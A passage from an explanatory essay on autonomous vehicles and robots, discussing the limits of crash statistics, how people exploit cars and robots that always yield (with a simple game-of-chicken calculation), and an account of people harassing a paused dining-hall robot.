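Crash rates also leave out much of what the argument over freezing is about, such as a car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes without being hit, or a driver who brakes hard and just avoids a robotaxi that has cut in. To isolate the effect of assertiveness, Waymo would have to run a more and a less assertive version of its software on the same streets in the same weeks, then publish how often other drivers braked hard, how long its cars obstructed traffic and how often they crashed.

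Even a basic comparison with human drivers is impossible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Zoox had 10 crashes serious enough to count, but outsiders can't calculate a rate without its mileage. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision by the summer of 2026, according to Electrek. Human drivers would have one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a record of none would be weak evidence that the robotaxis are safer.

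### People who take advantage of a cautious machine

People can exploit a car that always yields, the reverse of the earlier complaint that an influence-aware car can exploit cautious drivers. In 2018, the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed pedestrian crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. He argued that automated cars will avoid risk so reliably that pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity. Streets might become better places to walk, but the cars would be slow in busy areas, which could put people off using them.

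Some invented numbers show why reliability matters so much here. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 5 points to a pedestrian, being hit costs her 1,000, and waiting is worth nothing. If the car stops with probability y, she does better to step out when

5y − 1,000(1 − y) > 0

which requires y to exceed about 0.995. A driver who fails to stop one time in fifty keeps her on the kerb. A car that stops every time doesn't, and it will wait for as long as people keep coming.

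Designers can let the car roll forward while it can still stop, so that people are less sure it will wait. Waymo's rolling starts might have that effect, although observers saw them only after a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. The effect may wear off as people learn that the car always stops in the end. In the driving-simulator study described earlier, two of the three control methods lost their influence over people in repeated encounters.

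Anecdotal evidence suggests that people knew they could go ahead of a Waymo. In a radio interview carried by WHRO (2025), Bindley said that the more assertive driver usually goes first at a four-way stop, and that Waymos could be relied on to let others go but are now more likely to take their turn. Drivers could evidently have exploited the earlier behaviour, but nobody counted how often they did. People have also put traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets, but that is a different sort of prank, which probably works because the car detects an obstruction.

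The low rate of crashes with pedestrians doesn't show whether people take advantage of robotaxis. Crashes would be rare if people stepped out freely and the cars always stopped, which would fit Millard-Ball's argument, but they would also be rare if the cars drove skillfully and nobody exploited them. A proper test would be to compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of human drivers at the same crossings.

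Trautman saw people take advantage of a robot. A Caltech article written while he was working in the dining hall reports that people generally ignored the robot as long as it moved with purpose. Once it paused, individuals began to harass it, and sometimes a crowd gathered and kept it from moving again. Some people tried to force it into a corner.

If this is typical, stopping can make freezing worse. A robot that stops because it can't find a way through attracts people, who then block any remaining gaps. A fixed forecast of people's movements leaves out this effect, so it makes waiting look better than it is, just as it makes edging forward look worse. Delivery robots seem especially prone to this because they share the pavement with people who can surround them and have no reason to fear them.

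But Trautman gives no counts for his observation, which comes from a university dining hall where a robot was a novelty. People who pass a delivery robot every morning may not bother to corner it.
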